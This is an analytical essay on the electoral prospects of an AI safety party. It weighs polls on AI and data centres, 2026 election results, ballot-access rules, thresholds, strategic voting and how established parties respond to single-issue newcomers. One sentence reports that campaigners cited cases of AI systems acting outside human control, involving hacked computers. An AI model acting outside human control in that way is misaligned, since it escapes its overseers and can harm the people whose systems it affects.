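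These opinions are recent, and some may not be firm. E&E News' *What do people know about data centers* describes an earlier Politico poll of more than 2,000 people, many of whom said they would accept a data centre in their area even if their electricity bills rose a little. Many also said they knew little about data centres, and their views shifted noticeably with the information they received.

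There is plenty of evidence that voters agree loss of control is a danger, but very little on how they rank it against other issues. In the survey about the imaginary project, 62 per cent would want the engineer to stop it, which shows that Americans find the danger conceivable. Emerson also found that 63 per cent of voters were more concerned than excited about AI, while 14 per cent were more excited. Neither result shows how many people would base their vote on the issue. When people must choose between issues, only 1 or 2 per cent name AI, so presumably even fewer would name loss of control in particular.

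The evidence from Europe has the same gap. In January 2025 YouGov polled 2,344 British adults about AI for ControlAI, a group that campaigns against superintelligence. Eighty-seven per cent wanted a law requiring developers to prove that their systems were safe before releasing them, and 60 per cent wanted to outlaw AI smarter than humans. In a Eurobarometer survey for the European Commission from about the same time, 84 per cent of people in the EU thought that AI at work needed careful management. These figures do not show how people rank AI against issues such as hospitals or immigration, so they are a poor guide to how an AI safety party would do in an election. In Sweden's September 2026 election, when voters had to weigh all their concerns, hardly any chose the AI safety party RegleraAI.nu.

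### What the 56 per cent in the exit poll means

The exit poll that supporters of AI regulation have emphasised is much weaker evidence than it appears, mainly because of how the question works. It does not show that 56 per cent of American voters chose a candidate because of AI. If they had, a party devoted to the subject could win elections outright.

Asking voters whether an issue was a factor in their vote prompts them to consider it, and they can call it a major factor while saying the same about inflation, healthcare, immigration and the president. The published 56 per cent also combines those who called the issue crucial with those who called it only major. It does not show how many would have voted differently if the issue had never come up. A lifelong Democrat who dislikes data centres and voted for a Democrat who dislikes them too could honestly call the issue a major factor, even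 if they would have voted the same way without it.

Sources also differ on what voters were asked about. Gage says it was AI and data centres, while Reason refers to AI data centres. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) also reports that AI data centres were a major factor for over half of voters. NBC and CBS have long shared their exit polls with other broadcasters, so this is probably the same finding reported twice. If the question was about data centres, many voters may have been thinking of their electricity bills.

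Polls that made voters choose between issues gave different results for the same election. PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026), which covers an Associated Press survey of about 80,000 voters in all 50 states, reports that about four in ten called the economy the most important issue facing the country and about three in ten the state of democracy. *Exit polls of 2026 voters find Democrats had edge* (Knox, 2026) reports that voters in NBC's exit poll were also most concerned with economics. CBS News (2026) attributes the Democrats' gains to people who thought that the economy was bad or that their own finances had worsened.

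Most Republicans told CBS's interviewers that they did not want a data centre in their area, but they mostly voted for Republican candidates anyway. Republicans in Congress were on average friendlier to data centres than Democrats, according to Newsweek's ratings. Millions of people therefore stayed with their party even though they disagreed with it on a question they apparently cared about and had an alternative on the ballot. An AI safety party would be asking them to leave for a party with far less chance of winning.

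Reason argues that data centres mattered even though only three per cent of voters named them, because nobody would have named them in 2024 and people angry about rising electricity prices could have answered "the cost of living". Both points are fair, but the second is a problem for an AI safety party. If voters are angry about data centres because of their electricity bills, an established party can win them back by promising lower bills, without making AI any safer.

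Opposing data centres was popular, but it does not appear to have won votes by itself. Before the election, strategists from both parties told the New York Post that attacks on data centres were not working well, and Democrats who featured the subject in their advertising tended to do worse than those who did not. Reason argues that Democrats could hardly stand out by opposing data centres because candidates of both parties had turned against them. Candidates in difficult races may also have been the most willing to try a new subject.

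### When data centres were the only question

On the same day as the midterms, voters in 41 local contests across ten states decided measures on data centres, and they went against the industry in 40. They approved 27 measures that restricted or opposed data centres and rejected 13 that would have supported their construction. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a new review requirement for data centres and other developments.

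Almost 20 of the measures were in Ohio, where some communities banned data centres outright, while a town in Maine approved a 180-day pause. A few were only loosely connected to AI, such as a ban on certain battery storage systems in Emporia, Kansas. Voters on local measures often prefer to leave things as they are, which would help explain the 13 rejections, but in 27 places they had to vote yes to a new restriction. Persily saw little difference between Republican and Democratic areas.

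A ballot measure lets voters decide one issue separately from all the others. In Ohio, a Republican could vote for the ban on data centres and also for a Republican candidate for Congress who had welcomed the industry. A ballot measure therefore removes the second and third links of the chain, and needs only a majority of voters to agree with it.

The 40 victories therefore greatly overstate what a party could gain. A party needs a person's only vote in the general election, and if it is a single-issue party, it offers that person influence over AI but nothing on schools or taxes. The places that held these votes were also unusual. Most of the country didn't have to think about a data centre, but in these places somebody had proposed or feared one, and enough residents or officials cared to get the question onto the ballot.

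People's reasons for opposing data centres were also mostly local. In August 2026 researchers at the University of Massachusetts asked 1,000 American adults about data centres in their communities. Sixty-five per cent were opposed, including 76 per cent of Democrats and 52 per cent of Republicans. Asked why, 28 per cent mentioned the environment, often water, and 15 per cent mentioned quality of life, such as noise. The same researchers argue in Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) that Republicans' ties to an unpopular industry may have cost them votes. Even if they did, few of those votes may have had anything to do with the dangers of advanced AI.

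Some objections went beyond water and noise. People in Buchanan's focus groups called data centres "soulless" and complained that hardly anyone works in them, and some wondered whether they would be used for surveillance. When moderators explained that data centres keep services such as Netflix running, someone replied that those services already worked fine. Mamo thought voters felt that the world was changing too fast and slipping out of their control, rather than being angry about any one thing AI had done. Brookings' *Why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms* similarly describes data centres as a convenient proxy for larger arguments, including about billionaires and inequality.

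An AI safety party could appeal to that feeling of losing control, and the appeal would be more honest than it sounds, since the party fears loss of control too. But its goal can quickly diverge from that of people who oppose a local data centre. If a town blocks a data centre and the company builds in the next state, the town has got what it wanted, but a party that wants to stop superintelligence has gained almost nothing, because the company can train the same model there.

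### What makes an issue matter more

Those who want more people to rank AI first may hope that events will bring this about. Pew asked nearly the same open question in earlier midterm years, by telephone and among registered voters, and the answers about guns show how much a shock can raise concern about an issue. In August 2006, fewer than one in 200 people wanted candidates to talk about guns. In June 2018, four months after a gunman killed 17 people at a school in Parkland, Florida, 8 per cent did. By July 2026, guns no longer had their own line in the results.

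Nuclear accidents are the closest comparison with AI, because they helped everyone picture a technical risk that experts had long argued about. Sweden's Green Party, founded by activists in 1981, won 1.5 per cent of the vote in 1985. In April 1986 a reactor exploded at Chernobyl in Ukraine, and the wind carried fallout over Sweden. In the 1988 election the Greens won 5.5 per cent and entered parliament. Chernobyl was not the only cause, since more than two years had passed and a disease that was killing thousands of seals along the coast that summer had made the environment a leading issue in the campaign. In 1991, during a recession, the party fell to 3.4 per cent and lost every seat.

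The gap between accident and election was much shorter in Germany. The state of Baden-Württemberg voted sixteen days after an earthquake and tsunami wrecked Japan's Fukushima nuclear plant on 11 March 2011. The Greens doubled their share to 24 per cent and went on to lead a state government for the first time. They had been polling well for months because of a dispute over a Stuttgart railway station, so again the accident helped a party that was already growing. Angela Merkel's national government soon decided to close all of Germany's nuclear plants, and in the 2013 federal election the Greens won 8.4 per cent, less than in 2009.

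In both countries, the party already had candidates and members before the accident. PauseAI's leaders likewise argue for building a movement before a crisis. The parties' gains faded within a few years, so an AI disaster might help a party in only one election.

Climate research suggests that a disaster might not win over everyone. In *Wildfire Exposure Increases Pro-Environment Voting within Democratic but Not Republican Areas* (2020), Chad Hazlett and Matto Mildenberger compared votes on environmental ballot measures in California before and after fires. Support rose by five to six percentage points among people living within five kilometres of a recent fire. There was almost no effect beyond about fifteen kilometres, or at any distance in strongly Republican areas. People seem to have interpreted the fires according to what they already believed. Neither party in the United States is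 yet identified with AI in this way, since 51 per cent of adults told Pew that they agreed with neither on the issue. A disaster might have less effect once the parties have taken sides.

AI incidents have so far been too mild to show whether a serious one would change how voters rank the issue. By August 2026 campaigners could cite several cases of AI systems acting outside human control, but in October AI was still not voters' top concern. Those cases involved hacked computers, and few voters knew anyone harmed by them.

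Layoffs would reach far more people, but they might help established parties rather than one organised around AI safety. A voter who loses a job to software has an economic problem, and every established party has something to offer on unemployment, even if none yet has a robust set of policies for workers displaced by AI, as Mamo admitted of the Democrats. In Wlezien's terms, mass layoffs would make the economy more of a problem, and pollsters would probably record most of the change under the economy rather than AI.

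Media coverage of an issue makes people consider it more important. In the early 1980s Shanto Iyengar, Mark Peters and Donald Kinder showed people in New Haven, Connecticut, a week of television news into which they had secretly edited extra stories on a chosen subject. Viewers who saw more stories about weaknesses in America's defences came to rate defence as more important. In June 2026 the communications firm Narrative Strategies (2026) asked 1,033 registered voters what they had recently seen, read or heard about. It found that 48 per cent had come across a lot about AI, compared with 36 per cent for healthcare costs, but healthcare still ranked far above AI in every list of voters' priorities. Much news about AI concerns new products and share prices, which give voters little reason to change their vote.

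Campaigns can supply that reason by giving voters someone to blame. Axios' *Data center uproar scrambles the midterm election* (2026) describes how scattered local protests grew into a national movement over the summer, while candidates of both parties hurried to distance themselves from projects their own leaders had courted. In Ohio, the Democrat Sherrod Brown spent millions on advertisements calling his opponent, Senator Jon Husted, "the face of data centers".

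Opponents of regulation sometimes give AI safety candidates publicity by attacking them. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* quotes Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI on Alex Bores, a New York Democrat who supports AI safety laws. According to Calvin, Bores was polling in single digits in a congressional primary before the industry's largest super PAC began to attack him. Bores lost by a few thousand votes to a rival who had also co-sponsored New York's AI safety bill. Calvin wants such laws and has reason to play up the backlash, but the attacks did turn an obscure candidate into a national figure. A party as small as RegleraAI.nu is unlikely to attract such attacks until it looks capable of winning seats.

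## How votes become seats

Even with willing voters, an AI safety party has to get onto the ballot, make itself easy to find there, and win enough votes for a seat. The main obstacle differs by country. In Sweden almost anyone can stand, but a party below 4 per cent of the vote normally wins no seats. Britain gives each seat to the candidate with the most votes in that constituency. Germany requires new parties to collect thousands of signatures to get onto the ballot.

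### Getting onto the ballot

To stand in an election, a new Swedish party only has to notify the election authority at least 30 days before election day. To protect its name, it also needs 1,500 documented supporters, according to *710 miljoner skäl till reformer* ("710 million reasons for reform", 2026), a report by Valsedelskommittén, an official committee on ballot papers. A party that leaves its name unprotected cannot stop strangers from standing under that name. Valmyndigheten's newsletter *Nyhetsbrev för partier* (2026) gives 2 March as the 2026 deadline for protecting a name, so a party founded that summer would have been too late to protect its name for the election.

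The Dutch rules require more money but not much more effort. A party without seats must pay a deposit of €11,250 and collect 30 written declarations of support in each district where it wants to stand, or 580 to stand everywhere. It gets the deposit back if it wins three quarters of the votes needed for one seat. ODIHR (2026), the election-monitoring office of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, found that 27 parties reached the ballot in the October 2025 election and that the electoral council refused five others for not correcting errors in their papers. Small parties told ODIHR's experts they had struggled to raise the deposit.

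Getting on the ballot is much harder in Germany. A new party needs a separate list of candidates in each of the sixteen states, and each list needs handwritten signatures from 0.1 per cent of the state's voters, up to 2,000. The figures in *Constituency nomination*, a guide from the federal returning officer (Bundeswahlleiterin), add up to 27,328 signatures nationwide in 2025, and the local authority must certify that each signer may vote. A German movement of about 300 people, the size of PauseAI's largest march, would need to find about 90 signatures per member to get a party on the ballot nationwide.

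The 2025 election also came seven months early because the government had collapsed. Many small parties complained about the signature rule, but the chair of the federal electoral committee replied that the law allowed no reduction, according to the minutes from Bundeswahlleiterin (2025). Parliament had cut the requirement to a quarter of the usual number for the 2021 election, which took place during the pandemic.

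To run in an election, a new party in Denmark must collect about 20,000 signatures within 18 months. Before the 2022 election, 230 parties had permission to collect them, and five new ones succeeded. *A Party Led By Artificial Intelligence Is Trying To Run* (Felton, 2022) reported that the Synthetic Party, a project with a chatbot as leader, had 12 signatures two weeks before the vote.

In New Zealand, a party needs 500 paying members to register, according to the Electoral Commission's *Party registrations due soon* (2026). Only registered parties can compete for the party vote, which determines each party's share of parliament. In Britain, each candidate needs ten signatures and a £500 deposit, which the state keeps if the candidate wins less than 5 per cent of the vote. A party that stood in all 650 constituencies would need £325,000 for deposits, and an AI safety party could expect to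 lose nearly all of it because few of its candidates would reach 5 per cent.

American rules for getting on the ballot differ by state. New York requires an independent candidate for statewide office to collect 45,000 signatures in six weeks. To keep its place on the ballot, a party must then win 130,000 votes or 2 per cent of the vote, whichever is more, in every election for president or governor. In 2024 only Donald Trump and Kamala Harris appeared on the state's presidential ballot. Georgia requires a new party's candidate for the US House to collect signatures from 5 per cent of the district's registered voters. No third-party candidate had met that requirement between 1943, when the state introduced it, and 2022, when a federal appeals court upheld it.

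### Ballot papers and airtime

The main practical challenge for a new Swedish party is supplying its own ballot papers. It avoids most of this work only if it won more than 1 per cent of the vote in either of the last two parliamentary elections. The state then pays for its papers, and election officials lay out a version with the party's name in every polling place.

Printing ballot papers is cheap. Valmyndigheten (2026) charges 350 kronor for each black-and-white design and 66 kronor per 1,000 copies. Sweden has about 6,300 polling places and 2,500 early voting sites, so a party that wanted 100 papers at each would need 880,000 copies and pay just over 58,000 kronor (roughly €5,000). Delivery is harder, because parties usually have to bring the papers to the polling places on the morning of election day. If each volunteer could supply five polling places, the party would need about 1,260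 volunteers.

Valsedelskommittén wants officials to deliver all ballot papers, starting with the 2029 European election. Only parties that won more than 1 per cent of the vote last time, or that collect 10,000 statements of support, would have their own ballot papers. To vote for any other party, voters would have to write its name on a blank one. This would suit an AI safety party fairly well, because its likely supporters spend a lot of time online and could sign a digital statement much more easily than they could deliver ballot papers to polling places.

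Voters also have to hear of the party. Dutch broadcasters give every party on the ballot some free airtime, but in 2025 they planned separate debates for larger and smaller parties (ODIHR, 2025). Small parties had relied on cheap online advertising to make up for this. In October 2025, Google and Meta stopped carrying political advertisements in the EU when a new EU regulation on them took effect, and ODIHR found that some parties lost an inexpensive way to reach a wider public. In Britain, a party generally earns a television broadcast by standing in a sixth of a nation's seats. In England, that means 91 candidates and £45,500 in deposits.

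### The price of a first seat

According to Valmyndigheten, 6,834,413 people voted in the 2026 Swedish parliamentary election. Four per cent of that number is about 273,000. The four per cent threshold was slightly lower because only valid votes count, but it was still almost ten times the most RegleraAI.nu could have won.

A party that reaches 4 per cent of the vote wins about 14 of the 349 seats, or one for about every 19,500 votes, but a party one vote short of that wins none. A party with more than 1 per cent, about 68,000 votes in 2026, gets free ballot papers at the next two elections, and one with 2.5 per cent receives public money. A party can also enter parliament by winning 12 per cent in a single constituency, but that helps a regional party more than one whose supporters live all over the country.

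The Netherlands has no threshold beyond the votes needed for one seat. Its 150 seats are allocated nationally, so a party needs one 150th of the valid votes, or 0.67 per cent, which was 70,479 votes in 2025. A party needs nearly four times as many votes to win its first seats in Sweden, although Sweden has far fewer voters. A party with 4 per cent would do about equally well in both countries, but one with 1 per cent would win a seat only in the Dutch parliament. The Party for the Animals entered that parliament in 2006 with 1.8 per cent. Some parties are too small to win a seat even in the Netherlands. Jezus Leeft ("Jesus Lives"), which won 5,000 votes in 2021, skipped the 2025 election to concentrate on municipal ones, as DutchNews.nl (2025) reported.

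| Parliament | What a party needs for its first seat | Approximate number of votes |
|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | 0.67% nationally | 70,500 (2025) |
| New Zealand | 5% nationally, or first place in one electorate | 143,000 for 5% (2023) |
| Sweden | 4% nationally, or 12% in one constituency | 273,000 for 4% (2026) |
| Germany | 5% nationally, or first place in three constituencies | 2.5 million for 5% (2025) |
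| United Kingdom | First place in one constituency | Often under 20,000, all in one place |

High thresholds can produce very uneven results. In Germany in 2025, the left-wing politician Sahra Wagenknecht's new party won almost 2.5 million votes but no seats, because it fell about 9,500 votes short of the 5 per cent threshold. In New Zealand in 2008, New Zealand First won 4.07 per cent of the vote and no seats, while ACT won 3.65 per cent and five seats. ACT's candidate had won an electorate in suburban Auckland, and a New Zealand party that wins an electorate receives its full share of seats even if it misses the threshold.

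Britain seems to require the fewest votes to win a seat, but they must all come from one constituency. In 2024 a Labour candidate won South West Norfolk with fewer than 12,000. There is no obvious constituency where voters concerned about superintelligence are concentrated. The Greens won a seat in Brighton in 2010, when Caroline Lucas took 31 per cent of the vote there while the party took about 1 per cent nationally. They had spent years building up local councillors in Brighton, and Lucas had been a member of the European Parliament since 1999.

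### Wasted votes and Duverger's law

In *Les partis politiques* (1951), the French political scientist Maurice Duverger argued that elections with one winner per district tend to produce two large parties. Political scientists call this Duverger's law. First, a small party whose support is spread out wins far fewer seats than its share of the vote would suggest. In Britain in 2024, Reform UK won five seats with 14 per cent of the vote, while the Liberal Democrats won 72 with 12 per cent, concentrated in places they could win. Second, many voters expect this and choose one of the two leading candidates instead of their favourite, which is called strategic voting.

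Gary Cox, in *Making Votes Count* (1997), extended the argument to other systems. If a district elects M members, strategic voting tends to leave at most M + 1 serious competitors. A one-seat district tends to have two, because supporters of the third-placed candidate can decide which of the first two wins by switching their votes. The Netherlands votes as a single district with 150 seats, which puts almost no limit on the number of parties, so voters have little reason to abandon a small party that can expect a seat.

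Cox's result holds only if voters care who wins as well as what their vote expresses, and broadly agree on which candidates have no chance of winning. If everyone already knows the winner, or if two candidates are tied for second place, supporters of weaker candidates have less reason to switch to a stronger one. People who vote for an AI safety party as if they were signing a petition, as Häggström described it, would not switch at all, and they are probably the only voters such a party can count on in its first election.

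For everyone else, a simplified version of the choice is to vote for the new party N over an established party E if

p(N) × b(N) > p(E) × b(E),

where p is the chance that one vote changes how many seats the party wins and b is how much the voter would value that change. Someone who expects AI to kill everyone may put b(N) very high. But if the party is polling at 0.4 per cent in Sweden, p(N) is practically zero, because about 245,000 other people would also have to change their minds.

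When a party is polling at 3.9 per cent, the same threshold starts to attract voters, since a single vote might win the party 14 seats. Swedes call people who vote this way "Comrade 4 per cent", after the Social Democrats who used to vote for the Communists to keep them in parliament, where they would support a Social Democratic government. An AI safety party that took no side between the blocs could not expect such votes from either.

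### How a small American party helps its opponents

Suppose that in a race for the US House, a candidate who supports AI regulation would beat one who opposes it by 51,000 votes to 49,000. An AI safety party then enters and wins 4,000 votes, taking 3,200 from the supporter of regulation and 800 from the opponent. The opponent now wins by 48,200 to 47,800, because the new party drew most of its votes from the candidate closer to its own position.

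The harm depends on how close the race is and how unevenly the party draws from the two sides. In the usual example, Florida's presidential vote in 2000, George W. Bush won the state, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes, while the Green candidate Ralph Nader received about 97,000. Michael Herron and Jeffrey Lewis later used images of individual ballots to see how Nader's supporters had voted in other races, and estimated that about 60 per cent would otherwise have preferred Al Gore and 40 per cent Bush. The imbalance was smaller than many Democrats assumed, but Gore still lost many more votes to Nader's candidacy, on balance, than the margin.

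AI does not yet divide Americans clearly by party, so an AI safety party might take votes more evenly from the two major parties than Nader did. This would happen mainly where their candidates hold similar views on AI, so tipping the race would change little on that issue. Where the candidates clearly differ, most of the party's votes would come from the one with the better position on AI safety. Kuperman's plan to stand aside in swing states is meant to avoid this problem, but the party must first be on the ballot there, or at least credibly threaten to run.

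### Ranked voting and fusion

Ranked voting removes most of the risk. Voters number the candidates in order of preference. If nobody has a majority of first choices, officials eliminate the last-placed candidate and transfer those votes to the next choice on each ballot, repeating this until someone has a majority. Maine used this method for a US House race in 2018. The Republican Bruce Poliquin led on first choices with 46.3 per cent to 45.6 per cent for the Democrat Jared Golden, and two independents shared the other 8 per cent. After officials redistributed the independents' votes, Golden won with 50.6 per cent.

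An AI safety party could stand in a ranked-choice race without fear of helping its opponent win, and its first-choice votes would show how much support it has. It would still lose, since a candidate with 5 per cent is eliminated early. It might have some bargaining power, because the leading candidates would want to be its supporters' second choice. However, more than a dozen US states have banned ranked voting.

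Under fusion voting, a small party nominates a larger party's candidate, who then appears on the ballot once for each party. Officials add the votes together but report each party's share. In New York in 2020, about 386,000 people voted for Joe Biden on the Working Families Party line. The party is a left-wing group that usually endorses Democrats. Their votes counted as much toward the result as votes on the Democratic line, and also showed which party they wanted Biden to listen to.

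Fusion voting, which lets more than one party nominate the same candidate, would suit an AI safety party better than ranked voting does. The party could offer its ballot line to any Republican or Democrat who promised to back a particular bill, then show how many votes were cast on that line. A candidate who won by 3,000 votes, with 8,000 on the AI safety line, would have a good reason to keep the promise, though nobody could prove that those 8,000 people would otherwise have stayed at home. The party would have no members of its own in Congress, and it would still have to meet New York's strict requirements for staying on the ballot. Few other states allow fusion in practice, and the US Supreme Court ruled in 1997 that states may ban it.

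### Europe and the party for rejuvenation research

European Parliament elections have a reputation for favouring small parties. In 1980 Karlheinz Reif and Hermann Schmitt called them "second-order" elections. No national government depends on the result, so people feel freer to vote for a small party they like or to punish a large one. Sweden's Pirate Party won 7.1 per cent in the European election of 2009 and 0.65 per cent in the national election a year later, which suggests that such votes are easily lost.

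German rules also help small parties. Germany elects 96 members of the European Parliament from what is in effect one national district, and its Constitutional Court struck down a 5 per cent threshold for these elections in 2011 and a 3 per cent threshold in 2014. A new party can stand nationwide with 4,000 signatures. In 2024 the Partei des Fortschritts ("Party of Progress"), founded four years earlier, won a seat with about 0.6 per cent of the vote, or roughly 230,000 votes.

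The Party for Health Research, which the biochemist Felix Werth founded in 2015, has also tried this route and is much closer to the AI safety model. It later took a name that translates roughly as the Party for Rejuvenation Research by Conventional Medicine. Its only demand is that the state spend far more on developing treatments to reverse ageing. Like an AI safety party, it asks people to vote on a technical subject they rarely connect with elections, and its founder believes an enormous number of lives depend on this research.

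The party won about 23,000 votes (0.05 per cent) in the 2017 national election, 71,000 (0.19 per cent) in the 2019 European election and 49,000 (0.11 per cent) in the 2021 national election. Parliament had cut the signature requirement for the 2021 election, which may explain part of the increase since 2017. In the 2024 European election the party again fell far short of a seat. None of these results qualified it for public funding, which German parties receive if they win 0.5 per cent of the vote in a national or European election, or about 187,000 votes in 2019.

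The party did best in the European election, as expected, but even there it won less than a third as many votes as the smallest party to win a seat. Hardly anyone votes for a cure for ageing, although almost everyone would benefit from one. This is discouraging for an AI safety party, although AI is at least in the news every day and voters have someone to be angry with about it.

A first European seat may also become harder to win in Germany. EU governments agreed in 2018 that large countries must set a threshold of at least 2 per cent, which would raise the number of votes needed for one in Germany to about 800,000. The German parliament has approved the change, but it takes effect only when every member state has approved it, and in 2024 Spain had not. In smaller countries a European seat is already hard to win. The Netherlands has only 31 seats, so winning one takes around 3 per cent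 of the vote, several times the share needed for a seat in the national parliament. Sweden applies its 4 per cent threshold to European elections as well.

### Where a seat would be cheapest

Researchers comparing new parties across countries generally find that electoral rules affect how well the parties do more than whether they form. Robert Harmel and John Robertson counted 233 new parties in 19 democracies between 1960 and 1980. Parties also formed under winner-take-all systems, but those under proportional representation did better. Sweden in 2026, with 165 registered parties and eight in parliament, fits this pattern well.

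Simon Hug's *Altering Party Systems* (2001) explains why people start parties that seem bound to lose. In Hug's model, a group asks an established party to adopt its demand, and the party has to guess how many votes the group could take away. If the party guesses too low and refuses, the group has a reason to run. New issues make such mistakes more likely because nobody knows yet how many voters they will move, and this is especially true of AI. The model also implies that a group everyone knows to be weak gains nothing by threatening to run.

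In *Party System Change* (2006), Margit Tavits models the decision to found a party as depending on how hard it is to enter elections, the chance of winning votes and the value of holding office. In her data on established democracies, new parties were more common where entry was easier. They were rarer where governments settle much of their policy with unions and employers, because a seat in parliament is worth less there. Sweden has long governed this way, which is another small point against founding a party there.

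On these criteria the Netherlands is the best place to try. The party would need €11,250, 580 declarations and about 70,500 votes, and Dutch voters are used to small parties winning seats. A vote share of 0.9 per cent, the figure from the earlier made-up calculation, would win one seat in the Dutch parliament and none in Sweden, New Zealand or the Bundestag. It would probably also win a German seat in the European Parliament, as long as Germany has no threshold there. A share of 0.3 to 0.6 per cent, the range of the more cautious estimates, would not win a seat even in the Netherlands.

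A seat in the Dutch parliament would also be more useful to an AI safety party than a seat in most others. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and the Dutch government decides which of them it may export. A member of parliament could question ministers about this part of the AI supply chain, which matters to both the US and Chinese governments.

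## How established parties respond to a new rival on AI

A party that wins no seats can still change policy if a larger party adopts its demand in order to win back voters. Political scientists call this accommodation. Kuperman expects much of a US party's influence to come this way, and RegleraAI.nu was too small to hope for much more. But a larger party may also ignore or attack the newcomer, and the larger party's response affects how the newcomer does at the next election.

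### Ignoring, adopting or opposing

The political scientist Bonnie Meguid set out the theory that much later research tests in *Competition Between Unequals* (2005). Older models assumed that parties compete only by moving closer to voters' opinions or further from them. Meguid argued that a large party's response to a newcomer also changes the salience of the newcomer's issue, meaning how important voters think it is, and its ownership, meaning which party voters believe is most competent or committed on it. Many Europeans, for example, see green parties as the owners of environmental issues.

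| What the large party does | Salience of the issue | Ownership of the issue | Newcomer's vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores it | Falls | Does not change | Falls |
| Adopts the newcomer's position | Rises | Moves to the large party | Falls |
| Opposes the newcomer's position | Rises | Stays with the newcomer, more firmly | Rises |

If the large parties say nothing about an issue, many voters conclude that it doesn't matter much. If one of them adopts the new party's position, voters can get the same policy from a party that might govern. If a large party opposes that position, it draws attention to the issue and confirms the new party as the choice for anyone who disagrees with the large ones. When one large party adopts the position and another opposes it, the result depends on which of them acts more forcefully.

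The theory also explains why a large party might attack a newcomer that takes none of its votes. Meguid describes established parties using small ones to hurt their main rivals. In France in the 1980s, the governing Socialists denounced the far-right National Front, which was drawing many voters away from the centre-right. They also introduced proportional representation in time for the 1986 election, in which the Front won 35 seats.

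Meguid tested the theory on the votes of green and radical right parties in 17 Western European countries between 1970 and 2000, using election manifestos to classify how the main centre-left and centre-right parties responded. In the green party cases, a main party counted as ignoring environmental questions if they took up less than 5 per cent of its manifesto, or if its statements for and against were roughly balanced. Otherwise, it counted as adopting the issue if more than 60 per cent of the relevant statements were favourable, and as opposing it if fewer than 40 per cent were.

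In Meguid's study, a new party's vote was about six percentage points higher when both main parties opposed its position, and substantially lower when they ignored the issue or adopted it. But *Fertile soil* (Grant and Tilley 2018) notes that the two main parties never both opposed a green party in the years Meguid studied. The six-point figure must therefore come from the radical right, and it is weak evidence that a party worried about technology would gain in the same way.

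### Each response applied to an AI safety party

Ignoring an AI safety party is the easiest response for established parties and, for now, the most likely. They lose nothing by staying silent when a rival wins a few thousand votes, and few voters will ask them about AI, since only 1 to 3 per cent of Americans name it when they must choose one issue. A new party can do little about this by itself. It depends on accidents, journalists or a well-known candidate to make it awkward for larger parties to stay silent.

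A large party that wanted to adopt the issue could choose only the easiest part. Any Swedish government could promise the AI safety institute that RegleraAI.nu wanted, point to it whenever someone mentioned AI risk, and never propose a pause to the US or Chinese government. It would then have taken over much of the issue's ownership by funding a small agency. Meguid's data would not distinguish this from fuller adoption, because they record what parties wrote in manifestos, not what they did afterwards.

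The British Greens won 15 per cent of the vote in the 1989 European election, but no seats. By then the large parties had begun to compete for environmentally minded voters, and in 1990 the Conservative government published a long environmental strategy. In the 1992 general election the Greens won 0.5 per cent. Parties easily lose the support they win in European elections, and the Greens were also quarrelling among themselves, so the strategy does not explain the whole decline.

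If Meguid is right, a new AI safety party would benefit most from large parties opposing it, but they are unlikely to do so because politicians don't want to campaign against safety. A pause in AI development is much easier to attack, because opponents can say it would give China the lead. An AI safety party that wants a public fight is therefore more likely to get one by proposing a pause than by proposing an AI safety institute.

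### Does adoption really weaken a new party?

Grant and Tilley repeated Meguid's test for green parties alone, with 347 elections in 32 countries between 1970 and 2015. At first they found no sign that large parties could take green votes by adopting green policies. The picture changed when they took account of how long each green party had existed. Their estimate of what happens to the green vote when a large party adopts the issue, in percentage points, is

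−1.38 + 0.44 × (number of national elections the green party has contested).

A green party in its first election loses about 0.9 points. By the third the effect is close to zero, and by the sixth the party gains about 1.3 points, because its rivals are drawing attention to an issue that voters already connect with it. Both the loss and the gain are large for parties that averaged 3.8 per cent where they stood. The early loss is less certain than the later gain, since the figure of −1.38 is significant only at the 10 per cent level.

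A large party that wants to suppress a new rival has to act early, while the rival is still so small that the large party has little reason to think about it. For founders who want their party to last, the first three elections are the most dangerous. In Sweden, those elections span at least eight years, which is longer than many people who fear superintelligence think they have.

Later research on the radical right offers less support for Meguid's theory. Krause, Cohen and Abou-Chadi (2022), in *Does accommodation work?*, examined more than 350 responses by established parties in 108 elections between 1976 and 2017. They found no evidence that tougher positions on immigration reduced the radical right's vote. They also used surveys from 70 elections to follow individual voters. When an established party moved towards the radical right, it both lost more voters to the radical right and won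 more back, but the increase in losses was clearly larger.

One of their many tests did agree with Meguid. Radical right parties that had not yet reached 5 per cent lost a small share of the vote when established parties adopted their position. The result disappeared when the researchers changed their measures slightly, so they put little trust in it. *When shifting backfires*, a study of positions on the EU, finds that centre-right parties that became more Eurosceptic lost votes when they faced a successful radical right party.

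A large party that adopts AI safety can therefore expect to gain few votes, except perhaps from a very new rival. This weakens the threat behind Kuperman's plan, which works only if politicians believe that concessions will win voters back. Politicians may believe this anyway, as politicians across Europe have about immigration.

### Why greens and the radical right moved their rivals differently

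Votes for a new party do not reliably make larger ones adopt its cause, which makes a vote for RegleraAI.nu harder to defend. Tarik Abou-Chadi found in 2016 that the effect depends on the cause. He analysed 521 manifestos of established parties in sixteen Western European countries between 1980 and 2011, comparing each party with itself over time. When the radical right gained votes, established parties became more restrictive on immigration and wrote more about it. When green parties gained votes, established parties did not move significantly on the environment and wrote less about it.

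Abou-Chadi explains this partly by the type of issue. Immigration is a positional issue: voters want different things, so a party can move towards one group or another. The environment is closer to a valence issue, where nearly everyone wants the same thing, such as clean rivers, and parties compete over who can deliver it.

The other part of the explanation is issue ownership, or which party voters consider most competent on an issue. In surveys from Austria, Finland, France, Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden, 42 per cent of people who ranked the environment among the two most important problems named a green party as the most competent to deal with it. Only 16 per cent of those who ranked immigration that high named a radical right party. Talking about the environment therefore tended to help the Greens, while a conservative party could talk about immigration and hope to win those voters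 itself. Conservatives also had reason to accommodate the radical right because they might one day need its seats.

An earlier study by Jae-Jae Spoon, Sara Hobolt and Catherine de Vries found the opposite, that established parties wrote more about the environment when green parties threatened them. But it compared parties across countries as well as over time. In a country where people care a lot about the environment, the Greens will do well and other parties will write more about it, even if neither causes the other. Abou-Chadi avoids that problem by comparing each party with its own past, so his result is probably the better guide.

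AI safety is partly a valence issue, since nearly everyone wants humans to keep control of AI. But people disagree about whether to stop building more powerful systems, and parties can take sides on that question. A party that campaigns for "safe AI" in general risks repeating the experience of green parties, whose success led rivals to talk less about the environment. A specific and disputed demand, such as a ban on superintelligence, gives rivals a position to accept or reject.

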